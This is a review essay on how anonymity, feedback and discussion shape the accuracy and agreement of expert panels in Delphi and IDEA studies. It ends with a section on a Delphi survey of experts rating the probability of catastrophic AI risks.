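Anonymous panelists have no particular colleague to please, yet many still move toward the rest of the panel when they revise. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) looked to social psychology for explanations and concluded that some normative and informational pressure toward agreement remains in a Delphi panel, which can keep Delphi from outperforming cheaper ways of combining judgments.

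### Pressure without names

The median shows panelists where the majority stands. A panelist who puts a probability at 40% and learns that the median is 10% may lower her figure because she takes the median as evidence. She may also lower it because she feels uncomfortable being so far from the others, even though only the organizers know which answer is hers. Bolger and Wright argue that consensus strongly influences a panel's final answer, and that this can make the answer worse when a minority has good reasons to disagree.

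*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) gives a hint of this discomfort. In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich estimated geographical facts and crime statistics from isolated cubicles. On some questions, the other students would later see their estimates, without names. First estimates on these questions were closer together than on questions where estimates would not be shared, although no one had yet seen another student's answer. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have felt uneasy about submitting a figure far from everyone else's. However, most of the difference came from the crime questions, and only four groups answered each question under each arrangement, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

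Panelists can also convey status through their tone. Bolger and Wright warn that colleagues may treat a panelist's confidence as a mark of status even when it is a poor guide to what she knows. A panelist who opens a rationale with "anyone who has worked on dams will tell you" claims authority without giving a name. Confidence ratings alone can also mislead. According to a literature summary in *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*, people who saw how confident others were changed their predictions for the worse.

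People who write a lot can gain influence in the same way. In an experiment described in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, groups of 20 anonymous strangers discussed an estimate by text chat for three minutes. A group's average was more likely to improve if its most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the average as the truth. Yet talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones (the correlation was 0.05). Delphi organizers can limit this influence by giving each panelist's reasons similar space in the feedback.

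The organizers can also create influence by accident. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports an experiment that Becker and colleagues had published in 2017. In some of its groups, one randomly chosen person's estimate reached far more people than anyone else's. Nobody knew that such a person existed, but the group's average still moved toward that person's first estimate. The average's error fell by 43% when this pull was toward the truth and rose by 19% when it was away from it. An organizer who quotes the same panelist's rationale in everyone's feedback may give that panelist a similar advantage.

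### Who has to move

A panel can agree more after a round of feedback without becoming more accurate. Bolger and Wright argue that Delphi improves on the panel's first answers only if panelists further from the truth change their answers more than those closer to it, and if those changes are generally toward the truth. In the earlier example of five panelists, everyone moved the same fraction of the way toward the median, so the median did not improve.

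The majority's influence can easily work against this condition. Suppose five panelists give an event probabilities of 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 30%, and 30% is the best estimate the evidence allows. The mean is 12%. The panelist who said 30% is furthest from the others, so she has the strongest reason to doubt herself. If she lowers her answer to 15% and nobody else changes theirs, the panel agrees much more closely but its mean falls to 9%.

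Bolger and Wright want organizers to make panelists more willing to change their minds and to give them better clues about the right answer. They point to experiments in which people make a judgment, see an adviser's opinion and may then revise. People usually give their own opinion too much weight relative to the adviser's, though involving and motivating them reduces this bias. To provide better clues, Bolger and Wright recommend asking panelists for detailed reasons, showing these to the rest of the panel and getting everyone to evaluate them properly. In the example, the other four panelists might then learn why the fifth said 30%, instead of seeing only that someone did.

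It may seem odd that people underuse advice when Dalkey thought that his anonymous panelists had converged too much. But a change that helps an individual may do nothing for the group, as a simple identity shows. If the group's estimate is the mean, then

squared error of the group = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three panelists estimate 60, 90 and 120. They see their mean, 90, and each moves their estimate halfway toward it, twice.

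| Estimates | Group's squared error | Average individual squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 120 | 100 | 700 | 600 |
| 75, 90, 105 | 100 | 250 | 150 |
| 82.5, 90, 97.5 | 100 | 137.5 | 37.5 |

The average panelist is much more accurate by the end, so each was right to give the others' estimates some weight. But the group's estimate is no better than before, and the range of the final estimates is misleading because they are all too low, whereas the first estimates lay on both sides of the truth.

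### What anonymous numbers do to a group

Lorenz and colleagues found much the same thing with students in Zurich, who worked in groups of 12 and estimated each quantity five times. Between estimates they saw the group's mean, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth and nothing for agreeing with each other, so the others' estimates probably influenced them mostly as information about the right answer.

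Students who saw feedback converged strongly and grew more confident than students who saw none, but their groups did not become significantly more accurate. To measure how well a group's estimates surrounded the truth, Lorenz and colleagues in effect counted the estimates above and below it and took the smaller number. The best possible score was six. Feedback lowered scores by about one, so someone relying on the group's range would have been more likely to misjudge where the true value lay.

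Becker's experiment produced a more encouraging result. He and his colleagues recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as estimating the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a meal. In 13 groups of 40, each person had the same number of connections, saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, and then revised their own estimate twice. Control groups also revised twice but saw nobody else's answers.

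| Measure | Change with anonymous feedback | Change without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates | −43% | −3% |
| Average individual error | −23% | −3% |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | Not significant |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | Not significant |

In both experiments, anonymous feedback brought estimates closer together. Individuals also became more accurate on average in both, which Becker notes was found for the Zurich students in a later reanalysis. The results differ on whether the group's own estimate improved, but by less than it seems, because the error of the Zurich groups fell slightly, especially when students saw only the mean. Becker's simulations suggest that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size he found.

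Part of any improvement may come from showing people a mean. On the Zurich questions, most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. For example, Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometer, and the students' first estimates had a median of 130 but a mean of 2,644. When people who guessed low move toward such a mean, their estimates at first get closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues think this explains the slight improvement in their groups, and Becker expected it to help the median on his counting questions. Showing a Delphi panel its own median does not raise the typical estimate in this way.

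This does not explain why the mean improved in Becker's groups. The reason there seems to be the one Bolger and Wright would give, that people with larger errors made larger revisions. The correlation was 0.41, partly because inaccurate people tended to be further from the average they saw. Among people equally far from that average, it was still 0.25, so the less accurate ones seem to have been more willing to move. The groups where this pattern was strongest improved the most.

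In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja propose taking account of how strongly each person resists the others' estimates to improve group estimates. This makes sense if people hold firm because they know more, but experts who have publicly defended a position for years may hold firm for other reasons.

The benefit Becker found is not dependable. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, describes a larger test in which 100 groups of 20 exchanged only numbers. The mean became more accurate in 45 of the groups, which is no better than chance. In earlier experiments, including Becker's and the Zurich one, the mean had improved in 61% of trials. But groups in the new experiment again tended to improve when their less accurate members were easier to sway, and to get worse when their more accurate members were.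 The evidence therefore supports Bolger and Wright's condition more strongly than the claim that anonymous feedback usually satisfies it.

Becker mainly cared whether the group's central estimate improved, while Lorenz and colleagues also worried about people who use the spread of a panel's answers to judge how far to trust it. That worry remains even if the central estimate improves slightly, because a 43% fall in spread makes a panel look much more certain than a 10% fall in error justifies. Organizers can avoid misleading readers by publishing the spread of the first, independent estimates next to the final ones.

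In all these experiments, people made a private estimate before they saw anyone else's, as Delphi panelists do. This step seems to matter a great deal. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* argues that seeing other people's votes improves a group's decision if everyone has first voted independently, but otherwise makes it worse.

### Who gives way, and whether they should

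In real panels, people may change their answers for good or bad reasons. Bolger, Stranieri, Wright and Yearwood (2011) studied people who forecast Australian rules football matches and found that those who were less confident were more likely to change their forecasts. This helps a panel if less confident people are usually less accurate.

Written reasons could also help or hurt. If better reasons tend to come with better forecasts, a careful reader can learn from them. But some readers may pay more attention to the number of reasons on each side than to their quality. For these readers, feedback with reasons would work much like a median, even though it contains more information.

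Before crediting feedback with an improvement, researchers need to check what happens when people simply answer twice. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Rowe and Wright asked people to forecast economic and political events under three procedures, two with different kinds of feedback between rounds and one with none. Accuracy improved in all three, so a second look at a question evidently helped these forecasters even when they learned nothing about their colleagues' views.

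Rowe and Wright thought the similar gains came from different processes. They interpreted their results overall as support for the "theory of errors", according to which a panel improves because its less knowledgeable members move their answers toward those of the others while the more knowledgeable members keep theirs, as Dalkey's holdouts did. That may well describe the groups with feedback, but the control group shows that a panel can also improve without feedback. Becker makes a related objection to the 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, in which people working alone answered only once while groups answered repeatedly. The extra attempts could explain part of any advantage the groups had over individuals.

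*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) is the best-controlled study of revisions. A "virtuous" change is one that makes an answer more accurate. The researchers first collected answers and reasons from 30 people for ten yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. A new group of 252 participants answered the same questions, gave a reason, and stated how confident they were. They then each saw a selection of the earlier answers, resembling feedback from a Delphi panel of 7 to 19 people, and could revise their own.

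The researchers always chose the feedback so that two-thirds of the answers contradicted the participant's own. Some participants saw one argument for each side, reworded many times, and others saw three different arguments. Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, whereas Seaver's lone dissenters had switched about half the time. Bolger and colleagues compare their result with the advice experiments, in which people also gave too little weight to other people's views. They add that people can't move part of the way on a yes-or-no question.

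Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. Unlike the football forecasters, less confident participants did not change more often. This removes one way feedback might have helped, though most participants were fairly confident to begin with, at 77% on average. More varied arguments did not make people change more often overall, and neither the variety of arguments nor group size had a significant effect on accuracy.

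Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced. On most questions more people corrected a mistake than made a new one, but on one question many more made a new mistake than corrected one. People who were wrong still appear to have been more willing to change than people who were right. Most participants were right at the start on eight of the ten questions, so similar numbers of changes in each direction mean that a larger share of the wrong answers changed. For example, if 65 out of 100 answers are right and 35 are wrong, and five of each change, then about 8% of the right answers have changed and 14% of the wrong ones.

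The design also made the majority useless as evidence. Participants who gave the right answer saw a majority for the wrong one, and those who gave the wrong answer saw a majority for the right one. Since most participants were right on most questions, the majority they saw was usually wrong, and following it would have made them less accurate. In a real panel, most of them would have been in the majority. The experiment is therefore a good test of how easily people give way to an anonymous majority, but not of whether ordinary Delphi feedback makes panels more accurate.

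Participants changed their answers less often when they saw answers from a supposed panel of 10 than from a panel of 7, then more often again as the panel grew from 13 to 19. Bolger and colleagues speculate that people weighed the arguments in small panels, struggled with the amount of reading in medium ones, and followed the majority in large ones. *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, by Belton, Wright and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt this explanation. In what appears to be the same experiment, participants' median rating of how demanding they found the task was 53 out of 100, about the same as for ordinary computer work, and it did not rise with the size of the panel. People who read varied arguments did find the task noticeably harder than people who read the same ones repeatedly, but only in the largest panels.

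Written arguments can still persuade panelists who don't know who wrote them. Bolger and colleagues cite an experiment by Von Swol and Sniezek in which people were much more likely to accept advice that came with reasons, and written reasons had more effect than reasons given face to face. But nobody seems to have properly tested whether panelists should also learn about each other's status and confidence. Bolger and colleagues list this among the common choices in Delphi that lack laboratory evidence.

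### When there is only agreement to measure

When a panel rates something like the appropriateness of a treatment, researchers can see whether panelists moved, but not whether they should have.

Khodyakov and Chen, in *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, examined 1,846 cases in which someone answered the same question twice. The cases came from 55 people on two online panels, who saw the group's results and discussed them online between ratings. The second answer was closer to the group's median in 28% of cases, further away in 19%, and the same in the rest. People's engagement in the discussion helped predict whether they changed their answers and in which direction.

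If panelists were only giving in to the majority, few of them would have moved away from it. But these figures are also weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because people who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers. On a nine-point scale with a median of 7, someone who first answered 1 can only move closer to the median, and someone who first answered 7 can only move away from it, so random changes would produce movement in both directions. To measure the effect of the feedback, the researchers would have needed a group that rated everything twice without feedback.

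Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, compared two kinds of feedback in a real panel. Some experts saw summary statistics and reasons, and others saw only reasons. Both groups changed their opinions by about the same amount. On one of the questionnaire's two sections, agreement developed differently between the groups, mainly because it fell among the experts who saw only reasons. The statistics may have given the other experts a common figure to move toward, while reasons alone moved people in different directions. It is unknown which group ended up with better ratings. The experts wanted both statistics and reasons, but found the reasons slightly more useful.

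The kind of feedback probably matters less when panelists already mostly agree. *A randomized trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and Williamson, 2017) found no evidence of a difference between the three, but its panelists agreed closely from the start. They had little room to converge, so the result is weak evidence about panels that begin divided.

Agreement can rise even when nobody changes their mind. Belton and colleagues point to research showing that when a Delphi panel loses many members, those with dissenting views are more likely to leave. Suppose 14 of 20 panelists (70%) support a statement. If four of the six opponents don't return for the second round, support rises to 88%. In Meijering and Tobi's experiment, more experts dropped out of the group that saw statistics. If most of those who left were dissenters, the remaining members would have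 looked more united than the original panel.

Organizers can check whether dissenters are dropping out by comparing the first-round answers of panelists who stayed with those of panelists who left. Following up with dissenters would also help protect minority views. Wright and Rowe reviewed research on group forecasting in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* and concluded that people are most likely to change their minds appropriately when the group is varied and its minority views are protected.

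## Open discussion with private estimates: results from the IDEA protocol

IDEA panelists discuss the questions together, then revise their estimates in private. If private estimates are enough to prevent deference, panelists could argue openly, learn who has first-hand knowledge (from inspecting the dam being assessed, for example), and still give honest estimates.

Private estimates may not be enough to remove the influence of status. A panelist who answers privately does not have to please an eminent colleague, but if she believes him because he is eminent, she will still write down his figure. Panelists may also hold back in the discussion. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that people sometimes avoid defending an estimate because doing so would reveal that it is theirs. They accept that IDEA gives up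 the full anonymity of Delphi, but think a strictly anonymous second estimate largely prevents dominance and pressure to conform.

### Forecasting world events

IDEA's developers tested it in the IARPA tournament, on questions such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan from prison before April 2013. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one question in both rounds. They ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts and worked in groups of about ten, at first by email and later on a website with a discussion board.

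Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that IDEA performed well against both a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market. Some of their results were not statistically significant, and they warn that the study may have been too small to detect some important effects. They credit the discussion with clearing up ambiguous wording and spreading knowledge. Neither comparison tests the effect of keeping estimates private, because people whose forecasts are averaged don't talk to each other, and traders in a market exchange bets instead of estimates.

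In the tournament data, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues found that most participants had better Brier scores after discussion than before. The study had no group that answered twice without discussion, so they could not rule out that a second look at the questions alone improved the scores, as it did for Rowe and Wright's forecasters. Participants who posted more comments and shared or read more material were more accurate, but this doesn't show that posting helped, because conscientious forecasters probably do more research and also post more.

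Participants also gave narrower intervals after the discussion. Active participants' intervals were no narrower than other people's, which led Hanea, Burgman and colleagues to suspect that people became more certain because they saw everyone else's intervals, not because of the arguments. Among the 53 people who answered at least 20 questions in this tournament, those with narrower intervals were not reliably more accurate.

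The paper does not say whether participants used their real names, so it is unclear how much of this discussion was open. In the Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, forecasters knew their teammates only by online identifiers. They could still share predictions and criticize each other's reasoning, and Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report that discussion also improved their performance. Discussion can evidently be useful when participants don't know each other's job titles, although regular teammates could still earn a reputation under an identifier.

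### What discussion costs in independence

Averaging works best when panelists make different mistakes, and a discussion can lead them to make the same ones. Suppose each of *n* panelists has an error variance of *σ*², and the errors of any two panelists have a correlation of *ρ*. The error variance of their average is then

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

If discussion raised the correlation between panelists' errors from 0.2 to 0.3 in a group of ten, the error variance of the group's average would rise from 0.28*σ*² to 0.37*σ*², where *σ*² is each panelist's own error variance. Discussion would have to reduce *σ*² by about 24% to offset this increase.

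In *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018) examined this trade-off using forecasts of geopolitical events. They found that the loss of independence was relatively modest and that better group accuracy compensated for it. They measured dependence as the average correlation between group members' answers, taking account of how each event turned out. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe the dependence before and after discussion as effectively the same. These results are reassuring about discussion, but a group with a dominant senior member might lose more independence.

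The tournament also suggests a way around one drawback of anonymity. Panelists can't tell which colleagues have good records, but organizers who know the records can give those colleagues' estimates more weight in the average without identifying them. The 2017 study found that weighting people by their past performance, using Cooke's method, improved the groups' judgments. In the tournament's 2013–2014 season, the organizers also formed a group from the previous year's best forecasters, who did not know that their group was special. It did better than the other groups, and weighting its members by performance improved its results slightly more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

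### The Great Barrier Reef

Hemming and colleagues give a much fuller account of how estimates changed in their reef study. The 76 participants worked in eight randomly assigned groups of nine or ten. They answered 14 questions about quantities such as starfish density, water temperatures and the commercial catch of coral trout. Only 13 questions were scored, because the agency that recorded turtle strandings changed its methods during the study. Eighteen people dropped out after the first round, mostly because they were too busy, leaving 58 in groups of five to nine.

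The discussion was hardly more open than the estimates. Participants chose codenames and, for ten days, sent their comments to a facilitator, who compiled and emailed them to the group each day. About 30 participants had joined an introductory teleconference, but the groups never met for discussion. In practice, the process was close to a Delphi panel in which participants see everyone's individual estimates and reasons.

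To compare errors across different units, Hemming and colleagues put each best guess on a scale from 0 (the lowest guess anyone made) to 1 (the highest). They added 1 to the guess and to the true value, then took the absolute value of the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible score is about 0.3. The table shows how these errors changed, and how often the true value fell inside an interval that should have contained it 80% of the time.

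| Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of the median group | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Error of the average of all 58 people | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| True values inside the median group's intervals | 69% | 77% |
| True values inside the intervals of all 58 combined | 69% | 69% |

The median individual's error fell by about 17%, the median group's by 13%, and the error of all 58 people's averaged estimate by only 3%. Averaging had already canceled many of the individual mistakes that the discussion corrected. After the discussion, the groups' intervals contained only one more true value out of 13, but they were no wider.

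The groups' gain in accuracy could be luck. Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less accurate, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 29% of the time if discussion made no difference. The scale also makes some large changes look small. At least one person guessed 60 on the starfish question, so a guess of 0.5 counts as an error of no more than about 0.003, even though the true value was 0.14.

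People changed their minds fairly rarely. Forty-four of the 58 participants revised at least one best guess, but the typical participant revised only 3 of the 13 best guesses and 7 of the intervals. Thirty-six of those 44 became more accurate overall, and the typical person who revised moved closer to the truth on 67% of the guesses they changed. But when a group's average changed, it improved only about 52% of the time.

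Hemming and colleagues saw little evidence of groupthink and thought that participants had stuck too closely to their first answers. This is somewhat reassuring about conformity, but people who seldom revise their answers will also seldom learn from a colleague who knows more. Because estimates and comments carried no names, the study can't show whether participants would have revised their answers more in response to someone eminent.

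Some of the improvement probably had nothing to do with persuasion. The facilitator clarified two ambiguous questions between rounds, and the largest corrections on the starfish question mostly came from people who had misunderstood it. The media also began to report coral bleaching on the reef toward the end of the first round and covered it almost daily by the end of the discussion. Participants typically raised their estimates of how many reefs would show bleaching, but they might have done so without any discussion.

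### Predicting which findings replicate

The repliCATS project came closer to combining open discussion with private estimates. Participants read a published finding in the social or behavioral sciences and estimate the probability that a new study would find a statistically significant result in the same direction. Wintle, Smith and colleagues tested the method at a two-day workshop in Rotterdam in 2019, using 25 findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate (*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, 2023).

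Five groups of five people assessed all 25 findings. For each finding, participants spent about 15 minutes reading and entering a private estimate with their reasons. The software then showed the group's estimates and reasons under anonymized usernames, and the group discussed them face to face for about 15 minutes. Participants could therefore see who was speaking, and could often have guessed which first estimate was that speaker's. They then entered their second estimates privately.

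The average Brier score fell by 0.03 after discussion, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.04. Individual participants' scores had ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25 in the first round, so this was a worthwhile improvement. Twenty of the 25 participants became more accurate. Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 improved by an average of 13 percentage points, 121 got worse by an average of 11, and 250 stayed the same.

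About 68% of the changes were improvements, almost the same proportion as in the reef study, so arguing in person did not obviously lead people astray more often than exchanging comments under codenames. However, the tasks were too different for a proper comparison, and people in Rotterdam changed their estimates much more often, 60% of the time.

The right people also seem to have changed their estimates. Participants who rated their own expertise lower improved more, and those who rated it higher changed their estimates slightly less. The people who changed their estimates most ended up the most accurate. Bolger and Wright said a panel needs this pattern, and it occurred in groups whose members could see each other.

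One participant wrote that it was "really influential" to hear a colleague say during the discussion that she had repeatedly seen the pattern in her own data. A Delphi panelist could have put the same information in an anonymous rationale, though hearing it directly may have made it more believable. Another participant had become less certain "in the face of others' skepticism". The comment doesn't show whether this person was responding to good arguments or to the discomfort of being the only optimist.

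The workshop was a weak test of deference because few participants had a professor in their discussion to defer to. Of the 25 participants, 15 were graduate students, six were early in their careers, and only one described themselves as senior.

The average of the participants' estimates was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings, or 84%. With so few findings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, caution that most of the findings and most of the participants came from psychology, and that some participants may already have known how the replications turned out. The facilitators had asked anyone confident of knowing the answer to stay out of the discussion, but that person's estimate still counted.

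An accuracy of 84% is also not clearly better than what people achieve without discussion. In an earlier project on 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, a simple survey and a prediction market were each correct for 18 of them (86%). Surveys in other projects did much worse, with one as low as 58%. Accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on which findings are chosen, so comparisons between methods tested on different findings are unreliable.

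The repliCATS project was a larger test that allows a better comparison. It was part of SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. Fraser and colleagues describe how 550 people used the repliCATS software to assess 3,000 findings in 18 months. Some attended workshops and others exchanged written comments over several days. A few used more than one identity, so usernames did not always show who was speaking. A separate team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. Mody and colleagues compare the two approaches in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*.

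The results came out in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of the 164 papers that researchers tried to replicate did replicate by the most common criterion. By each team's most accurate measure, repliCATS predicted 76% of outcomes correctly and Replication Markets 78%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Choosing the best of several measures afterward slightly overstates both teams' accuracy.

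The gap of two percentage points is too small to be evidence that IDEA's combination of discussion and private estimates beats a market in which people trade on their opinions. The result also suggests that 76% is more realistic for repliCATS than the 84% from Rotterdam.

### A comparison with people who answered alone

None of these IDEA studies had a group that answered twice without any exchange, but Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) included one in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, such as the height of the tallest building in the world. In one condition, 92 students answered every question twice on their own. In two others, groups of eight to ten discussed each question for 90 seconds and answered privately before and after.

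The students in each group sat in separate cubicles in the same room and typed their arguments into a chat page. The page listed every member's first estimate and how confident they were. Gürçay and colleagues do not say whether the page also showed names, but they suggest that the students did not already know each other. The experiment therefore tests written discussion among strangers, with hardly any of the social pressure of a meeting.

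Students who worked alone did not significantly improve on any of the 16 questions. Those who had a discussion improved on 12, whether the researchers paid them for their own accuracy or for their group's. On the question about the tallest building, the median error fell from 2,093 to 948 feet among students paid for their group's accuracy and from 1,723 to 1,148 feet among those paid for their own. Among students who worked alone, it fell only from 1,770 to 1,673 feet. On about two-thirds of the questions, students who had a discussion were significantly more accurate than those who did not.

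This is good evidence that a second look was not the main cause, at least on trivia questions that people answer in a minute or two. The statistics are less conclusive than they appear, because the tests treat the students as independent. Students who have just talked to each other tend to make similar errors, and each condition had only about ten groups.

The tests also mostly concern individuals, who can become more accurate without improving the group's estimate. In this experiment, though, the less accurate students changed their answers more. On 12 of the 16 questions, the most accurate member of each group changed their answer less than the others did, and on all 16 the least accurate member changed theirs more. Part of this is unavoidable, since a student whose first answer is far off has to change it more to correct it.

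It is less clear that the talking helped, because the students also saw each other's numbers. Gürçay and colleagues proposed a simple model of how people revise. If a student in a group of *n* thinks that *c* of the others will do worse than she will, her second estimate is

(*c*/*n*) × her first estimate + (1 − *c*/*n*) × the group's median

For example, suppose a student in a group of ten expects to beat six of the others and first answers 1,000 feet when the median is 2,000. The formula predicts a second estimate of 1,400 feet. Its predicted second estimates were more accurate than the students' first estimates on 15 of the 16 questions. The formula does not use anything written in the chat, so moving toward the median would have been enough to improve accuracy.

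Two further results support the same conclusion. Gürçay and colleagues applied the scoring and tests from their own experiment to the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, and the results agreed, even though the Zurich students had exchanged only numbers. They also had three people classify the chat messages from their own experiment. The kinds of messages a group wrote explained only about 3% of the variation in its errors, and groups in which someone claimed to be an expert were not significantly more accurate.

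### Which comparison is missing

In every study described here, participants made their second estimates privately. The studies differ in what participants could see during the discussion and in whether anyone answered twice without a discussion.

| Study | Identity during the discussion | Group that answered twice without an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, world events | Online; use of real names not reported | No |
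| Hemming and colleagues, reef | Codenames, comments relayed by email | No |
| Wintle and colleagues, replication workshop | Face to face, with anonymized usernames on the estimates | No |
| Gürçay and colleagues, trivia | Typed chat between cubicles; use of names not reported | Yes |

The change from the first round to the second combines the effects of thinking again, seeing other people's numbers, hearing their reasons, reading a clarified question and, in the reef study, following the news. The experiment by Gürçay and colleagues rules out thinking again as the main explanation for its own results. It did not test the effect of privacy, because students in all three conditions made their second estimates privately.

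To test whether privacy helps, researchers would need to have every group hold the same kind of discussion, then tell half of the groups that colleagues will see each second estimate with a name beside it. If the named estimates were less accurate, or closer to those of the most senior member without being more accurate, that would be evidence for keeping estimates private. Other groups could argue under codenames, to test whether the discussion should be anonymous too. None of these studies had an arm that revealed who had given which second estimate. The closest comparison is Seaver's mixed format, in which people read their estimates aloud, and it made almost no difference to accuracy.

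Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that attaching names to the second estimates wiped out a third of the improvement seen in Rotterdam, or 0.01 on the Brier scale. Given how much participants there varied, researchers would need roughly 200 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and more if people in the same group tend to change together. Each participant would have to assess 25 findings, which took two days in Rotterdam.

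The panels would also need real differences in rank. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold in groups whose members want to gain status or withhold information. For example, a junior scientist on a government panel may sit across from the person who will review her next grant application.

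## How AI risk panels have used anonymity

Several panels have estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. None of them appears to have shown names to some panelists while hiding them from others, so their results can't show how anonymity affected the estimates. They are still useful as examples of how organizers handle identity on such questions. One panel also published many of its members' comments, a rare record of how experts argue about AI risk anonymously.

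### A Delphi study with 272 experts

The comments come from a Delphi study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them.

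The researchers invited people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let others nominate themselves through a public form. Panelists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Participants who nominated a colleague knew of at least one other person who might take part.

Panelists estimated probabilities only for the risks they said they had expertise in; 120 claimed expertise in dangerous AI capabilities and 34 in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than other experts do, and may worry most about the risks they work on. Anonymity can't correct either bias, because both are present before anyone sees a colleague's answer.

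### What counted as a catastrophe

For each risk, panelists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organizations and governments take no additional precautions, and once for a scenario with cost-effective precautions. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy.

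"Dangerous capabilities" tied for the highest average severity. The category covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. On average, panelists gave it a 21.5% chance (95% confidence interval: 16.9% to 26.4%) of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 under business as usual, and a 12% chance with precautions.

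Financial losses alone are enough to reach the threshold for catastrophic harm, so the chance of such harm is not the chance that a million people die. In a comment on unemployment, one panelist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the harm would count as catastrophic, even in a future that is good for society overall.

Panelists also seem to have read the threshold differently. Three of the published comments, on false information, cyberattacks and scams, put it at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years. The comment on scams adds that AI-enabled fraud already costs more than that each year. On that reading, a catastrophe by 2030 is close to certain, but a panelist who pictured a single $100 billion disaster could reasonably give a low probability.

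The panelists' estimates varied widely. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of opinion within the panel. If 100 to 120 people answered, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, which is more than the average itself. Many panelists must therefore have given estimates well below 21.5%, and some far above it. For example, if three-quarters of the panel had said 7% and the rest 65%, the average would be the same and the standard deviation about the same, but the median would be only 7%.

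Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks overlap, and the study's press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining their probabilities into a single figure.

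### What panelists saw and how they responded

Before revising their answers, panelists saw histograms of the group's ratings and read each other's unsigned comments. The histograms showed more than the median and quartiles that Dalkey gave his panelists. Someone who put a probability at 60% could see how many others had given a similar answer.

The paper describes feedback before both later rounds, but the captions to its sample feedback mention severity only for Round 3. Panelists may therefore have had just one chance to revise their catastrophe estimates after seeing the group's. The researchers also pre-filled each panelist's earlier answers. This saved time, but a panelist who changed nothing kept her old estimate, whether or not she still believed it.

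A language model summarized the comments, and its summary appeared above them. In the sample summary on AI systems pursuing their own goals, the model wrote that "skepticism dominates" about whether cost-effective precautions would be enough, which reveals the majority's view almost as clearly as a median would. It also singled out one panelist's prediction that by 2030 leading AI models could complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, enough to sustain attacks on critical infrastructure. A busy panelist might read that prediction and skip most of the 12 comments below the summary, which would give the panelist who made it extra influence, as in Becker's experiment.

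Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how far estimates moved between rounds, and MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, shows only Round 3. The researchers have posted their data online, so others may be able to calculate the changes. The large standard deviation shows that the panel still did not closely agree about dangerous capabilities after three rounds, but it could have been even more divided at the start. Another 58 people left before the end, and if many of them were dissenters, their departure would have made the panel look more united.

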